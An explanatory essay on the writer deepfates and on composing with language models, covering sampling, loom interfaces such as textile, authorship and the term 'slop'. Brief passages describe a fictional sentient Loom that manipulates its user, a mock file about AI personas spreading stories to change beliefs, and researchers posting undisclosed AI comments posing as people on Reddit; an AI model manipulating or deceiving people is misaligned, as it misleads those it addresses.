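# deepfates on writing with language models

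## Who deepfates is and how a person can write with a language model

deepfates is the pseudonym of an AI engineer and writer in San Francisco who composes texts with language models and builds software for doing so. A language model is a program that continues text: someone supplies a few words and it produces more. Some people use one to order a finished piece. Others work inside the piece, a phrase or a paragraph at a time, so that the person and the model both supply wording. "Cyborg writing" is a handy description of this shared way of composing, though it isn't deepfates' own label. Far more people have probably met the word "slop", which deepfates helped to popularize as a name for unwanted AI-generated content.

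On the code-sharing site GitHub, deepfates (2024) identifies as an "AI engineer, writer, and concept artist". From 2023 to 2025 deepfates was hacker in residence at Replicate, a company that runs open-source AI models online for customers and that Cloudflare bought in November 2025. deepfates wrote the company's newsletter, ran its Twitter account, organized events, and added more than forty image and video models to the service, many of which imitate a particular style, from *Twin Peaks* to Pixar. At one of the events, in March 2024, Karan Malhotra of the AI group Nous Research demonstrated WorldSim, a prompt that makes a chatbot act as the command line of an imaginary universe. Malhotra ran it through a program by the pseudonymous AI researcher janus. A recording of the demonstration drew more than 800,000 views. Since 2025 deepfates has been a member of technical staff at Upward Spiral,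 building interfaces for generating and selecting text to train models on.

deepfates's earlier work was with books. In *Attention is All You Need*, an essay for the Long Now Foundation, deepfates (2026) recalls moving to an abandoned hippie commune and reorganizing its library, with thousands of volumes and decades of notes heaped in an attic. deepfates then worked as a bookseller, curating shelves by day and working on AI at night, and moved to San Francisco. The same essay pictures a language model as a library that people have compressed into a crystal, which gives back the knowledge of a civilization if they ask correctly. deepfates compares only the library and the model, but one might also infer a similarity between a bookseller choosing books for the shelves and a writer choosing among a model's passages.

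The public sources on deepfates's method are a website, code, the Replicate newsletter, social media posts, and an account on Hugging Face, where people share models and datasets. Most of this material is programs that people can run and texts that they can read. Statements of theory are scarcer, so it is hard to avoid inferring what deepfates believes from what deepfates makes. Code is good evidence of what a writer can do with a tool, but weaker evidence of what the toolmaker believes. If a program saves every rejected passage, its users can go back to one, but that doesn't show whether deepfates often does so or thinks that others should.

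### How a model continues a text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page.

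Mira Murati (2022), then an executive at OpenAI, described GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, as repeatedly working out which word is most likely to come next. This is a good first description, but it omits what a writer most needs to know, which is how the software chooses a word. If it always took the most likely word, it would, in principle, produce the same page every time. In creative use, it normally picks each word at random in proportion to its probability, so likely words come up often and unlikely ones occasionally.

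Suppose, for simplicity, that only four tokens can follow the opening "The last ferry left at": "six" with probability 0.4, "midnight" with 0.3, "noon" with 0.2 and "dawn" with 0.1. Two separate draws agree with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, so the two texts differ from the first word seven times in ten. More lopsided probabilities only delay the split. If two runs had a 90 percent chance of agreeing at each token, they would still match after twenty tokens only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

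Once the texts have parted they tend to drift further apart, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If the text says a ferry left at midnight, the next sentence is more likely to mention darkness, and perhaps a crime, than if it says the ferry left at noon.

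Writers can also adjust how random the draws are by changing the temperature, T. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is usually P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). A token that is twice as likely as another at T = 1 is four times as likely at T = 0.5 and about 1.4 times as likely at T = 2. Repeated draws at a low temperature produce nearly identical text, and raising the temperature adds variety until, past some point, the text becomes nonsense.

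All of this applies to both base models and chat models, but writing with one is very different from writing with the other. A base model has learned only to continue text, from a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents. If a writer gives it half a resignation letter, it produces more of the letter. If they give it a question, it may produce an answer or four more questions, since its training documents also include lists of questions. It treats an instruction as more text to continue, so a writer who wants a gloomy story about a ferry has to start the story or type a title and byline that could appear above it.

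A chat model begins as a base model. Its developers then train it further, on sample conversations and on judgments of its answers, until it dependably replies as an assistant. This lets a writer make requests such as "make this shorter". But training toward answers that raters prefer usually narrows the range of likely answers, so a writer who asks for four versions may get nearly the same one four times.

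Another drawback has less to do with probabilities. In *the fantasy of machine assisted authorship*, an essay from the American Psychoanalytic Association (APsA), the writer recalls the rush of typing half-formed thoughts into a chat model and getting them back structured and polished. Three years and at least a thousand chats later, the writer felt just as insecure about writing as before. This is one person's testimony and can't establish much about chat models in general, but the trouble it describes is that the model developed the half-formed thoughts without the writer taking part.

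### Ghostwriter and collaborator

Suppose a woman in a harbor town wants to write a few lines about the day its ferry service ended. She asks a ghostwriter model for two hundred wistful words that mention the captain, and receives a complete draft with a title. She corrects the date, cuts a sentence about the winds of change, and sends the piece to the local paper.

With a collaborator model, she starts the piece herself: "The last ferry left at six, with nobody on board except". She asks for four continuations. One has the mayor waving at an empty quay, one has the ghosts of summers past, and one breaks off into a timetable. The fourth reads "the captain and a dog that did not belong to him, and both of them gazed out to sea, thinking of all they had lost." She keeps the captain and the dog, cuts everything after "him", and types "though it had a season ticket". Then she generates new continuations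 from there.

The sentence now has her opening, the model's dog and her joke. Her cut also changed what the model was likely to write next. If she had left the gazing in, the model would have computed its next probabilities from a text that included it, and more gazing would probably have followed. Cutting a ghostwriter's finished draft doesn't have this effect, because the later paragraphs are already written and build on the earlier ones. She can ask for a new draft, but then she is choosing between whole drafts, which makes it hard to keep the dog and remove only its feelings.

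People can use either a chat model or a base model for both collaboration and ghostwriting. They can ask a chat model for half a sentence, and a base model with the right opening will write an entire article. Base models suit collaboration because they continue from any point, even mid-sentence, and because their continuations differ. Chat models suit ghostwriting because they complete the tasks people give them.

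Collaboration is slow. The woman read four passages to keep eleven words, which would be far too much work for a letter about a parking fine. Collaboration can also turn into ghostwriting. Someone who repeatedly picks the best of four passages without typing anything is more or less letting the model write the piece.

### The original Loom

Branching tools for this kind of work date from the GPT-3 period, before ChatGPT made the assistant the usual way to use a language model. Less than a year after GPT-3's release, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell proposed in *Multiversal views on language models* (2021) that such a model be treated as a generator of many possible worlds. They started from the fact that two samples from the same opening can give two different stories. A writer can keep both, continue each, and then continue the continuations, so that the text becomes a tree.

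Reynolds and McDonell distinguish two ways a passage can be multiple. "Dynamic" multiplicity concerns what might happen next, such as whether the ferry arrives or sinks. "Interpretational" multiplicity concerns what the existing words leave open. If the captain is relieved in one continuation and grieving in another, the writer learns that the opening never settled how he felt. This may be more useful to someone drafting a story than seeing what could happen next, because it is about the draft and not the model. Reynolds and McDonell also allow for different degrees of involvement, from a person who only selects among the model's passages to one who writes back into the text, so that the person's words and the model's influence each other.

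The paper came out of work on Loom, a program that its developer built after becoming annoyed with AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on language models. No Categories' *Multiverse Writing*, a short notice of the paper, reproduces the developer's account. AI Dungeon let players edit and retry a passage but saved only one version of the story. Players could duplicate an adventure to try another path, but the game didn't show where the copies had forked, and after a few forks they had a confusing pile of adventures. The developer had found branching to be "a great power multiplier for co-writing", and built Loom for personal use with little documentation.

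In a version of *loom* on Fergus Fettes' GitHub account, the text is a tree of passages. A user writes an opening, asks GPT-3 for some number of continuations, called "children", and moves among them with the keyboard. The user can view the tree or read a single branch as an ordinary story, from the opening to the current passage. Users can rewrite a passage in place, or save the rewrite as a new sibling to keep the old wording. They can also split, merge and bookmark passages, or move them under a different parent. Any passage can have a hidden "memory", which is text that the program sends to the model but leaves out of the story.

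Two features let a writer work at a finer level than the passage. The first lets a user select a single token, step through the alternatives, and apply a different one. The second is a button called "Wavefunction", one of many physics terms in the project, which plots the possible continuations as blocks, with larger blocks for likelier tokens. The user can click a block to zoom in and then plot the continuations that follow from it. A writer can also type in a continuation of their own, and the program colors its path black. This shows how predictable their next sentence was, which a writer can't see from a chat model's finished draft.

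The documentation for *loom* defines it as "an interface for writing branching texts with generative language models". It then explains the program through passages from a recorded 45-minute session with it, including "Loom is a poem, and a poem is a clone of a universe." These passages don't explain the software well, but they are a good example of writing with a model, because the printed lines don't show which words a person typed and which the model generated and a person kept.

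"Loom" has since become a general name for any interface that generates several continuations from any point in a text and keeps them all as a tree. deepfates has also built one, called textile.

### The word "cyborg"

People use the cyborg as a figure for writing with machines in both a broad and a narrow sense. The broad sense comes from the philosopher Donna Haraway, who denied in her *Cyborg Manifesto* of 1985 that any basic line separates the technical from the organic. A writer for the magazine 421 applies this to language models, arguing that people do much of their thinking while writing or speaking, and have always done it with techniques they did not invent, such as syntax and genre, so there was never a pure human author for the machine to contaminate. This argument has some force as a reply to panic about AI, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the two ferry pieces, because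 if all writing is cyborg writing, the ghostwriter's customer is as much a cyborg as the woman who cut the gazing.

The circle around Loom uses the word more narrowly. In February 2023 Nicholas Kees Dupuis and janus published an essay called "Cyborgism" on the forum LessWrong. They wanted people to do AI safety research with language models instead of handing it over to autonomous AI agents. A cyborg in their sense is a person who has special tools for steering a model and enough experience to sense what it will produce, so that the tools extend the person's own agency. Loom was their leading example of these tools. By this standard the woman with the dog is becoming a cyborg, but the ghostwriter's customer is not. People still use the name for the circle, which also has a Cyborgism Wiki.

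deepfates' ties to this circle run through shared projects more than through the word. The WorldSim evening put janus's software in front of a large audience, and in 2025 deepfates and janus were among the hosts of a mock funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that its developer Anthropic had retired. (The mourners recited a chant that the model had generated for the purpose.) For the research at Upward Spiral, deepfates' own term is "coevolution", the study of how people and AI change together. In the 2026 essay deepfates writes that people have to "learn to model their minds as they learn to model ours". The first half of that is close to what Dupuis and janus ask of a cyborg, a practiced feel for the model. The second half goes beyond it. Their cyborg steers a model to extend a human's reach, whereas deepfates expects the person to change as well.

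## Branching and choosing in deepfates' loom, textile

People develop a feel for a model by watching it continue the same text many times, which a loom makes easy. deepfates built a loom called textile, originally loompad, that runs in a web browser on a computer or phone. deepfates' instructions introduce it as "a loom for language models", but its short description on GitHub is "choose-your-own-adventure story game". The reader of a choose-your-own-adventure book picks among pages somebody else wrote and would not be called its author, so whether a person using textile is an author depends on what it lets them do besides pick.

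### A session in textile

The woman in the harbor town could start by typing "The ticket office stayed open for a week after the last ferry." When she presses Enter, textile sends this to a model and brings back three continuations. (She can choose the model, because textile connects to OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies.) Suppose she gets these:

- "The clerk sold eleven tickets, most of them to tourists."
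- "Nobody had told the clerk."
- "It was a time of change for the whole community."

The three passages are siblings, and she flips between them with the left and right arrow keys. She chooses the one with the eleven tickets, presses Backspace to edit it, and changes its ending to "all of them returns". Then she presses Enter again, and the model continues from the text with her joke in it.

If she dislikes all three new passages, she can press Enter again to add a fourth. textile generates three continuations from a node, or passage, that has none, and one at a time after that. She can also press the up arrow until she is back at the opening, move sideways to the passage about the clerk whom nobody had told, and start a second story there without losing the first. Dots at the bottom of the screen show how many branches exist at her current position, and pressing Escape opens a small map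 of the whole tree. textile saves everything in her browser as she goes. She can export the current branch as plain text for the local paper, or the whole tree as JSON, a structured format that other programs can read.

She can also set how much the model writes at a time:

| Setting | Where a passage stops | Token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Word | After a single word | 12 |
| Sentence | At punctuation | 120 |
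| Paragraph | At a blank line | 400 |
| Page | No set stopping point; a longer chunk | 900 |

The setting determines how often she can choose. At Page, the model can write nearly 700 words before she can reject anything. At Word, she chooses every word, but many of these choices are between identical options. Reynolds and McDonell point out that a model often gives its top token a probability above 99 percent, in which case three draws will match about 97 percent of the time (0.99³). They suggest "adaptive" branching, in which the program collects distinct tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold, so that the tree forks mostly where several tokens are plausible. textile's fixed lengths are simpler, but the writer has to guess where a story might turn. She might switch from Sentence to Word just before the clerk gets a name.

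textile looks like a Game Boy, Nintendo's handheld console, with a direction pad and buttons on the screen. deepfates defends this on practical grounds: "The aesthetic is fun but the controls are genuinely good for this." Getting around a tree takes four moves (back to the parent, on to a child, and left or right to a sibling), and a direction pad has four directions. It is less good for typing. Someone on a phone can generate and choose with one thumb but has to bring up a keyboard to change a word, which probably tilts phone users toward choosing.

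The instructions for *LoomPad*, nomeforme's variant of textile, seem to describe an older version of the program. They list A and B buttons for generating and editing, and settings for temperature and the maximum number of tokens. They don't include the four named lengths or auto-loom, textile's automatic mode, so deepfates probably added both later. By May 2026 textile also had a server to sync data with other programs through Automerge, a library that merges changes people make on different devices.

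### What a chat window leaves out

deepfates gives two reasons for preferring a loom to a chat window. One is that most chat interfaces draw a single continuation from the model's probabilities and hide the rest. The other is that a conversation with a model develops a character of its own, yet chat interfaces treat it as disposable. Users can't branch from the middle of it, and they lose its structure when they share it. Other people who build looms have come to similar conclusions. The developer of a 2023 plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian complains in *Branching Text Generation in Obsidian* that a chat box shows "one roll of the dice", and that the discarded branches are often more interesting than the one the user kept.

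The point about probabilities is right, but three samples are still not many. In the earlier example, where "dawn" had a probability of 0.1, three samples would miss it 73 percent of the time (0.9³). The original Loom could plot the probabilities, but textile's instructions don't mention such a view, so a writer who wants to find the dawn ferry has to keep pressing Enter. The complaint about disposable conversations is a little too strong for chat products that let users regenerate an answer and return to the old one. Keeping track of a dozen forks in these products is still awkward, and AI Dungeon's players had the same problem.

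Some evidence suggests that seeing alternatives changes what people write. Researchers at MIT's Computer Science and AI Laboratory had five students each write a short essay on a philosophical question after up to twenty minutes with a chat model. The students then explored a "multiverse" of alternatives that AI agents had built for the same question, and all five revised their essays. But every student used chat first, and people often revise an essay when given a second chance. A fairer test would give half the students another twenty minutes of chat instead of the multiverse.

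### How much five choices contribute

Suppose the woman types only the opening, then keeps one of three passages in each of five rounds. The model writes 15 passages and she keeps 5. If she had expanded every node, it would have written 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 passages, and the tree would have 3⁵ = 243 complete branches. Her first choice sets aside 162 of those branches, though she can go back for them.

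Information theory can measure what her choices add in units called bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among three equally likely passages carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and five such choices carry 5 × log₂ 3 = log₂ 243, or about 7.9 bits. If the model had already filled in the whole tree, someone choosing at random would reach her branch on average once in 243 attempts.

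This is the most information that five choices can carry. If one passage is so much better that she has an 80 percent chance of picking it and a 10 percent chance of picking each of the others, the choice carries only about 0.9 bits. If two of the three passages are nearly the same, she is in effect choosing between two, and the choice carries at most 1 bit. Chat models often produce near-identical passages, and according to *Mode Collapse*, an essay on the pseudonymous writer Gwern's website, raising their temperature doesn't bring the variety back.

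Even 7.9 bits is a small part of the information in a text. Suppose the five sentences come to 200 tokens, and each token carries one bit on average, as much as a coin toss. The text then carries about 200 bits, nearly all of which came from the model's random draws.

The measure also leaves out most of what she might do besides choosing, including her opening and her edits. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern makes a similar estimate for an AI-generated illustration and counts each kind of contribution separately. Five to ten rounds of picking the best of four images come to less than 20 bits, and so does a prompt of about 40 characters, at half a bit per character. With the other adjustments the total is under 65 bits, compared with less than 10 for the usual careless blog illustration. Gwern treats all of these figures as upper bounds. At half a bit per character, the woman's opening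 sentence comes to about 31 bits. Her small joke, "all of them returns", has 19 characters and comes to 9.5 bits, which would be more than all five of her choices combined. The comparison is rough because Gwern's rate is for image prompts, which are very predictable, and a joke is presumably less so.

Rejected rounds don't show up in the 7.9 bits either. If she throws out three passages and asks for three more, she is choosing one of six, which can carry 2.6 bits instead of 1.6. Nor does the decision to stop. Ending the piece after the third sentence when she could have gone on to the fifth is a choice too, and can be a hard one to make with a machine that always has more. (In "Loom interface", a fictional text on deepfates' site, the narrator becomes addicted to the key that makes new branches.)

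A choice that carries few bits of information can still improve a text a lot, because bits don't measure quality. Whitaker (2024), in *More=Better?*, compares two image generators that use the same model. One makes a single image, and the other makes four and picks the best. People should prefer the second generator's image 80 percent of the time, since the single image has a one-in-five chance of being the best of the five. With textile's three passages, the figure would be 75 percent if the writer's taste matches the reader's. This applies only to one passage at a time, however. The best of three passages may lead to poor continuations, and a writer often finds this out only after generating from it, which is a good reason to keep the other two.

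### Auto-loom

textile can also do the choosing. In auto-loom, the user sets the number of rounds to one, two, three or "infinite". In each round a model generates branches, a model judges which of them to continue from, and the program moves on to the next round from there. "Infinite" stops after 25. If every round produces three passages, this comes to 75 passages, of which the program follows 25, and nearly 40 bits of choosing that no person did. At the Page setting the story could run to 22,500 tokens, or about 17,000 words.

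deepfates invites users to "Watch a story write itself", and while auto-loom runs there isn't much else for them to do. They have already chosen the opening, the model, the length setting and the number of rounds. Afterwards they can go back through the tree, edit a passage, or carry on by hand from a sibling that the judge passed over. This makes short runs useful for scouting. The woman could let auto-loom go three rounds from her opening to see what kind of story it suggests, and then return to the ticket office and write her own.

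Longer runs depend more on the judge's taste, and textile's instructions give no standard for judging. If the judge is a chat model, it will probably favor the kind of prose that raters liked during its training, and it may well choose "a time of change for the whole community".

As deepfates describes it, auto-loom also settles on one branch in each round and builds on that. *Narrative Studio* (2025), a research program for branching stories, instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which extends various branches some distance, scores the results, and passes the scores back to the earlier nodes. It then explores high-scoring branches more often, while still trying neglected ones now and then. It can therefore find that a dull sentence has a good continuation, much as a person can in textile by pressing the up arrow and trying a sibling. Others have automated looms specifically for base models,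 including McCoy, Taylor and McMullen in *AUTOLOOM*, which is a separate program from auto-loom.

### Whether choosing is writing

If a model can do the choosing, is a person who only chooses writing? One argument that they are comes from theories that describe creativity as variation followed by selection. *NarrativeLoom* (2026) applies such a theory to stories. Ten AI personas propose what happens next, and the user picks. On this view, the person who picks does half of the creative work, and perhaps the harder half. Yet even NarrativeLoom's users can edit both the plot and the finished prose. In *Material for Thought* (2026), which presents another story tool named Loom, selecting is only one of an author's four activities. The author also sets up the characters and their goals, watches a simulation of them, and introduces new events. These design decisions can't prove anything about authorship,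 but the designers evidently thought that writers would want to do more than choose.

Reynolds and McDonell reached this view by watching people use their tool. Users could produce coherent and interesting passages by "curation alone". When an interface made it easy to generate text and harder to change it, users became passive and relied almost entirely on the model. Reynolds and McDonell thought this could be fun, like a text-adventure game, and useful for exploring, but it fell short of the two-way influence they wanted. They also found that poor design could easily damage users' feeling that the work was theirs. They had only five test users, so their findings are closer to a designer's observations than to the results of an experiment.

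textile does fairly well by their standard, since editing takes one key, just as generating does. It does less well on rearranging, which Reynolds and McDonell counted among the things people did better than models. Its instructions describe no way to merge two branches or move a passage to a new parent. If the woman wants the tourists from one branch and the uninformed clerk from another, she has to combine them by editing.

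People who mostly choose among a model's outputs don't always claim to have written the result. The person behind *Language Ex Machina* started with a single heading, curated the text on Loom, made occasional small edits, and credited the essay to the model, code-davinci-002. Others see the human part as essential. In Electronic Book Review's *Off Center Episode 13*, the interviewer calls David Jhave Johnston's way of making poems with AI "cyborg authorship." Johnston agrees with the interviewer's suggestion that the poems would not have come from the machine's raw output alone, or from Johnston sitting alone every morning.

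This is a good test, and five bare choices don't pass it. The model wrote every word after the opening, and someone choosing blindly could have reached the same branch. Once the tickets are all returns, the model would be much less likely to write the piece by itself. But choices also add up. Someone who made 200 of them, a few words at a time, could contribute over 300 bits without typing anything after the opening. If they were steering toward something they had in mind, it would be odd to deny that they were writing. So whether choosing counts as writing depends on how finely a person chooses and what they are choosing for.

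A reader who sees only the finished branch can't tell any of this, because textile's plain-text export leaves out the rejected passages. A text made with five careless choices can look the same as one made with 200 careful ones. *First Cloth* (2026), a short tree from another loom called coloom, shows more of the process by labeling each passage with the name of the person or model it came from.

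## Published texts and the question of who wrote them

At least one text that deepfates has published seems to have its joins showing. *Loom interface*, a twelve-minute read on deepfates' website, opens as the abstract of a research paper about a mixed-reality device for directing swarms of software agents. A table of contents lists sections on philosophy, architecture and use cases, but none of them follows. Instead a nervous narrator describes getting access to the Loom and hearing a warning: "Be judicious with the Option key." (On Apple keyboards this is the key marked ⌥, and in the story it makes new branches.)

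The page then changes style every few paragraphs. In a product description, the user steers household robots by touching points in a story. A second narrator sinks into addiction. A manual explains the Option key, and a solemn voice warns mortals not to press it. Finally "you" press it, and the Loom wakes up and talks to you. It begs you to stop, and you let go of the key. The page ends mid-sentence on the words "The Loom".

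### Signs of several continuations

The most likely explanation is that deepfates had a model continue the same material several times and put the results on one page. The passages keep starting over. The first narrator discovers that branching is dangerous, then the second begins with "At first" and makes the same discovery. The manual explains the Option key right after two stories about it, and a later passage introduces it again, though someone writing straight through would normally introduce it only once.

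The passages also contradict each other. The narrators find endless branches, but in the manual the branches go three layers deep before the software replaces them with summaries. The imagery hardly varies, though, and the same four passages contain both a labyrinth and something "fractal". Separate samples from one model could easily differ in their facts and share their imagery in this way. The broken last sentence is also consistent with this explanation, because a program that reaches its token limit stops even if it is mid-sentence.

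The last three passages don't look like siblings, though. Each begins with "You press the Option Key", but they refer back to one another. In the third, the Loom's voice has changed from the chorus it was before, so whoever or whatever wrote it had the earlier passages to work from. The page may therefore hold several alternatives from a common opening, followed by a single branch.

All of this is inference, since deepfates doesn't explain on the page how the text was made. A person could have asked a chat model for an abstract, then a horror story, then a manual. A parodist could also have written it all by hand, though writing that many labyrinths would have been hard work. If the loom explanation is right, deepfates let readers see some of the alternatives that a writer usually throws away, which fits deepfates' complaint that chat windows hide them.

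Near the end the narrator says that "you are no longer the sole author of your narrative". It would be a mistake to read this as deepfates' own view of writing with a language model, though it would make a neat motto. In the story it is "the true horror". The fictional Loom is sentient, feeds on the user's curiosity, and manipulates the user toward its own design, whereas deepfates recommends the real textile for its good controls and for what it lets people see. And if a model generated the sentence, deepfates may have contributed only the decision to publish it, which doesn't show agreement. deepfates may have kept it just because it was funny for a model to write a line revealing a second author.

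### deepfates as a suspect

*Deep Fates program* is a mock secret file from the "Memetic Resilience Division" of the Long Now Foundation, a real organization for which deepfates has also written in earnest. It uses the format of the SCP Foundation, a website where volunteers write reports on imaginary monsters, with a code number, rules for containing the threat, and a list of incidents. The threat is a program of AI personas that spread stories to change what people believe, possibly across parallel timelines. The officials can't work out whether deepfates, the program's originator, is one person or a name that several actors share.

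Much of the file is real. It lists deepfates' website, several of deepfates' code projects, and the Cyborgism Wiki. Its incidents include the outbursts of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and a cryptocurrency craze around an AI persona called Truth Terminal. A skeptic who looks up the addresses will find that they lead to deepfates, which makes the story more convincing and also promotes the website.

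The file dates the Sydney incident to April 2023, about two months after it happened. Since the file is about history slipping between timelines, the wrong date could be a joke. It could also be a model's error that deepfates noticed and liked, or one that nobody noticed. At the end, the officials address the reader, whose copy may have come from another timeline, and welcome them to the program.

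None of this is evidence that several people write as deepfates. The deepfates file on GitHub begins "I am deepfates" and describes a single career. But it also lists a chatbot "avatar" of deepfates, and people can train models to imitate a particular person. So the officials' question is silly as a theory about deepfates, but it is sensible to ask whether deepfates, a model, or both wrote any one text.

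The authorship of Replicate's newsletter was clearer. In *Replicate intelligence #1*, on May 24, 2024, deepfates greeted subscribers with "Hey, it's me, deepfates from the internet". In the editor's note, deepfates offered them "DIY hacker stuff" instead of more news about closed AI platforms, and promised to read their replies at staff meetings "until they tell me to stop". deepfates signed the note, and signed again at the bottom after asking "the one person who read this far" whether they wanted more research, more weird tweets or romantic advice. In *Replicate intelligence #6*, deepfates apologized for sending such a short letter after a long week.

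A model could generate any of these sentences, but it couldn't have had deepfates' long week, and somebody still had to read the replies. Subscribers knew from the signature whom to hold responsible if nobody read them. The signature doesn't prove that deepfates typed every word, and most of the news items between the two notes are unsigned.

Signed company writing like this may be getting rarer. In *The human voice*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) notices more and more AI-generated text in the publications of the big AI companies. The text is smooth and very rarely signed, and Sloan asks, "Who wrote this?" Sloan prefers the note in which Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had AI help with the mathematics, but Sloan finds the note "so clearly and beautifully human".

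### How "slop" caught on

On May 7, 2024, seventeen days before that first newsletter, deepfates commented on someone else's post on X: "Watching in real time as 'slop' becomes a term of art." deepfates predicted that the word would enter the dictionary as a term for unwanted AI-generated content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Other people were already using the word.

The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, quoted the post and turned it into a rule of conduct. Willison uses language models constantly and promotes them as tools, but he had come to think it rude to share their output without reviewing it. His example was an AI-generated travel guide from Microsoft that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. He wrote that not all AI-generated content is slop, but that the word is perfect for content that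 someone generates mindlessly and thrusts upon a person who didn't ask for it. He later shortened this definition to "both unrequested and unreviewed".

The word itself is much older. Making Science Public (2026) traces the noun to the fourteenth century, when it meant dung or slime. It came to mean liquid waste in the seventeenth century and rubbish, such as bad television, in the twentieth. When Willison called it a "brilliant neologism" on the social network Mastodon, someone replied that blog companies had used it around 2015 for the content they churned out, but couldn't find a reference.

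In Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, Deni Ellis Béchard finds references to AI slop from as early as 2022 and credits deepfates, "a poet and technologist", with popularizing the term in 2024. On the *Hacker in Residence* page, deepfates mentions this credit and adds, "I maintain it was mostly Simon". This seems about right, since *The Guardian* and *The New York Times* both quoted Willison on slop within five weeks of his post. His blog was also the easiest place to read what deepfates had written for a while, because X banned deepfates that June. In *Replicate intelligence #4*, deepfates says the ban was for adopting the old Twitter logo as a profile picture and announcing "WE ARE SO BACK". Still, deepfates made the comparison with spam that Willison built on, and the prediction came true when Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025.

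Merriam-Webster's editors define slop as low-quality digital content that people produce with AI, usually in quantity. Unlike Willison's definition, theirs leaves out whether anyone asked for the content or checked it. Other people now call any model output slop. A columnist in The Star compares the resulting complaints to the attacks that mainstream critics once made on pop art (*Everyone complains about 'AI slop,' but no one can define it*, 2025).

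Whether a text like *Loom interface* is slop depends on the definition. It isn't slop by Willison's, since readers have to go to deepfates' website to find it, and deepfates presumably read the passages before publishing them. It is slop by Merriam-Webster's only if it is of low quality. In March 2026 Willison quoted a Bluesky user who defined slop as something that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce. A text that takes twelve minutes to read and a few key presses to make would be slop by this definition, but the eleven words that the woman in the harbor town kept after reading four passages would not.

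Béchard wants people to keep the narrower meaning because cheap, fast production has often led to something better. Eighteenth-century London's Grub Street was notorious for hack writing, but it also gave Samuel Johnson an early living, and B-movie studios trained Francis Ford Coppola and Martin Scorsese. This is a fair argument against dismissing everything people make with AI, but it fits some uses of a model better than others. Coppola and Scorsese learned to direct by directing, and someone who cuts and rewrites a model's sentences likewise gets practice at writing. Someone who leaves auto-loom running for 25 rounds and posts the result gets very little. Béchard also credits both Willison and deepfates with taking care to specify that not all AI content is slop. Willison did so explicitly, but the only hint of it in deepfates' post is the word "unwanted".

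### Willison's rule and a reply to it

In April 2025 Willison used the word "slop" for content that people had reviewed. Over four months, researchers at the University of Zurich had posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, to measure whether they could change people's minds. The researchers read each comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful. In one, a "center-right centrist" described how his Hispanic wife's relatives had immigrated, though neither he nor his wife existed. Willison called the comments "grade A slop" because they were unrequested and undisclosed. Reviewing them didn't fix this, because readers still thought they were arguing with a person.

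Willison (2026) guards against a similar deception on his own blog. He announced on March 1 that he writes any text there that expresses opinions or uses the word "I". He lets a model proofread his posts, update documentation for his code, and draft the introductory file for a project. But he edits these drafts to remove claims like a feature "is designed to help make code easier to maintain", objecting that the model made up this reason for the decision.

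The harbor woman would have the same problem if she sent the local paper her sentence about the captain and the dog as a memory of the ferry's last day. The model made up the dog, and many people in town might believe it was real.

The developer Thomas Ptacek, who uses models as copyeditors, goes further than Willison. His first rule, which Willison quoted with approval in September 2026, is "You may not use a single word an LLM suggests to you." This would rule out almost everything people do with a loom. *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similar view of everything from memos to novels, even when a person gives the model detailed notes and edits the result. It argues that writing is part of thinking, that AI prose is vague and wrong in ways that are hard to notice, and that using it without a label is rude and misleading.

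The best reply to Willison comes from another policy that he has praised. Sophie Alpert allows engineers to write with AI but requires them to stand behind every idea and every sentence. If a reviewer asks what a line means, the engineer can't answer that the AI wrote it. On this view, the writer has to mean the sentence, wherever the words came from. People already say "I" in words that somebody else wrote, as when a politician reads a speechwriter's line or a couple repeats their wedding vows. A loom suits this way of writing because a writer can reject passages until one expresses what they think, then correct whatever is slightly off.

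Willison has done something similar with a journalist. Before *The New York Times* quoted him on a social network for AI agents, the reporter asked him to confirm that the bots' chatter had "intrigued" him. Willison could tell that this description of his state of mind was wrong. He answered that "entertained" was more accurate, and the paper used his word.

But it's easier to reject a wrong word than to notice a sentence that is nearly right. Alpert warns that every rephrasing changes the meaning, so a writer may approve a fluent sentence that is only close to what they had in mind. Standing behind a sentence also works better for opinions than for facts. If a model writes that the ferry company behaved disgracefully, the woman can think it over and decide that she agrees, but if it writes that there was a dog, her agreement doesn't make that true.

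She could keep the dog in a short story, because readers don't expect the events in a story to have happened. They also don't assume that the narrator is the author, so Willison's rule, which he offers only as a policy for his own writing, would make little sense for *Loom interface*. The rule would fit deepfates' newsletter much better.

### Credit and disclosure

Readers may feel cheated by AI-written text even when the person who put their name to it means every word. Paul Graham, a founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote in May 2026 that he had never knowingly finished reading an email that a person had signed but AI had written, because "It feels like being lied to". Fortune (2026) points out that writers have long relied on editors, and artists on studio assistants, without anyone calling it unethical. But people did care how much the assistants contributed. In the late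 nineteenth century, one sculptor went to court over a claim that his assistant, whom the press called a "ghost", had completed his sculptures.

Graham's reaction gives writers a reason to keep quiet about using AI, and many do. Fast Company reports a survey in which 94 percent of readers wanted to know when AI had written something. It also reports a 2025 audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles, which estimated that about 9 percent were partly or fully AI-generated and that only about 5 percent of those included a disclosure.

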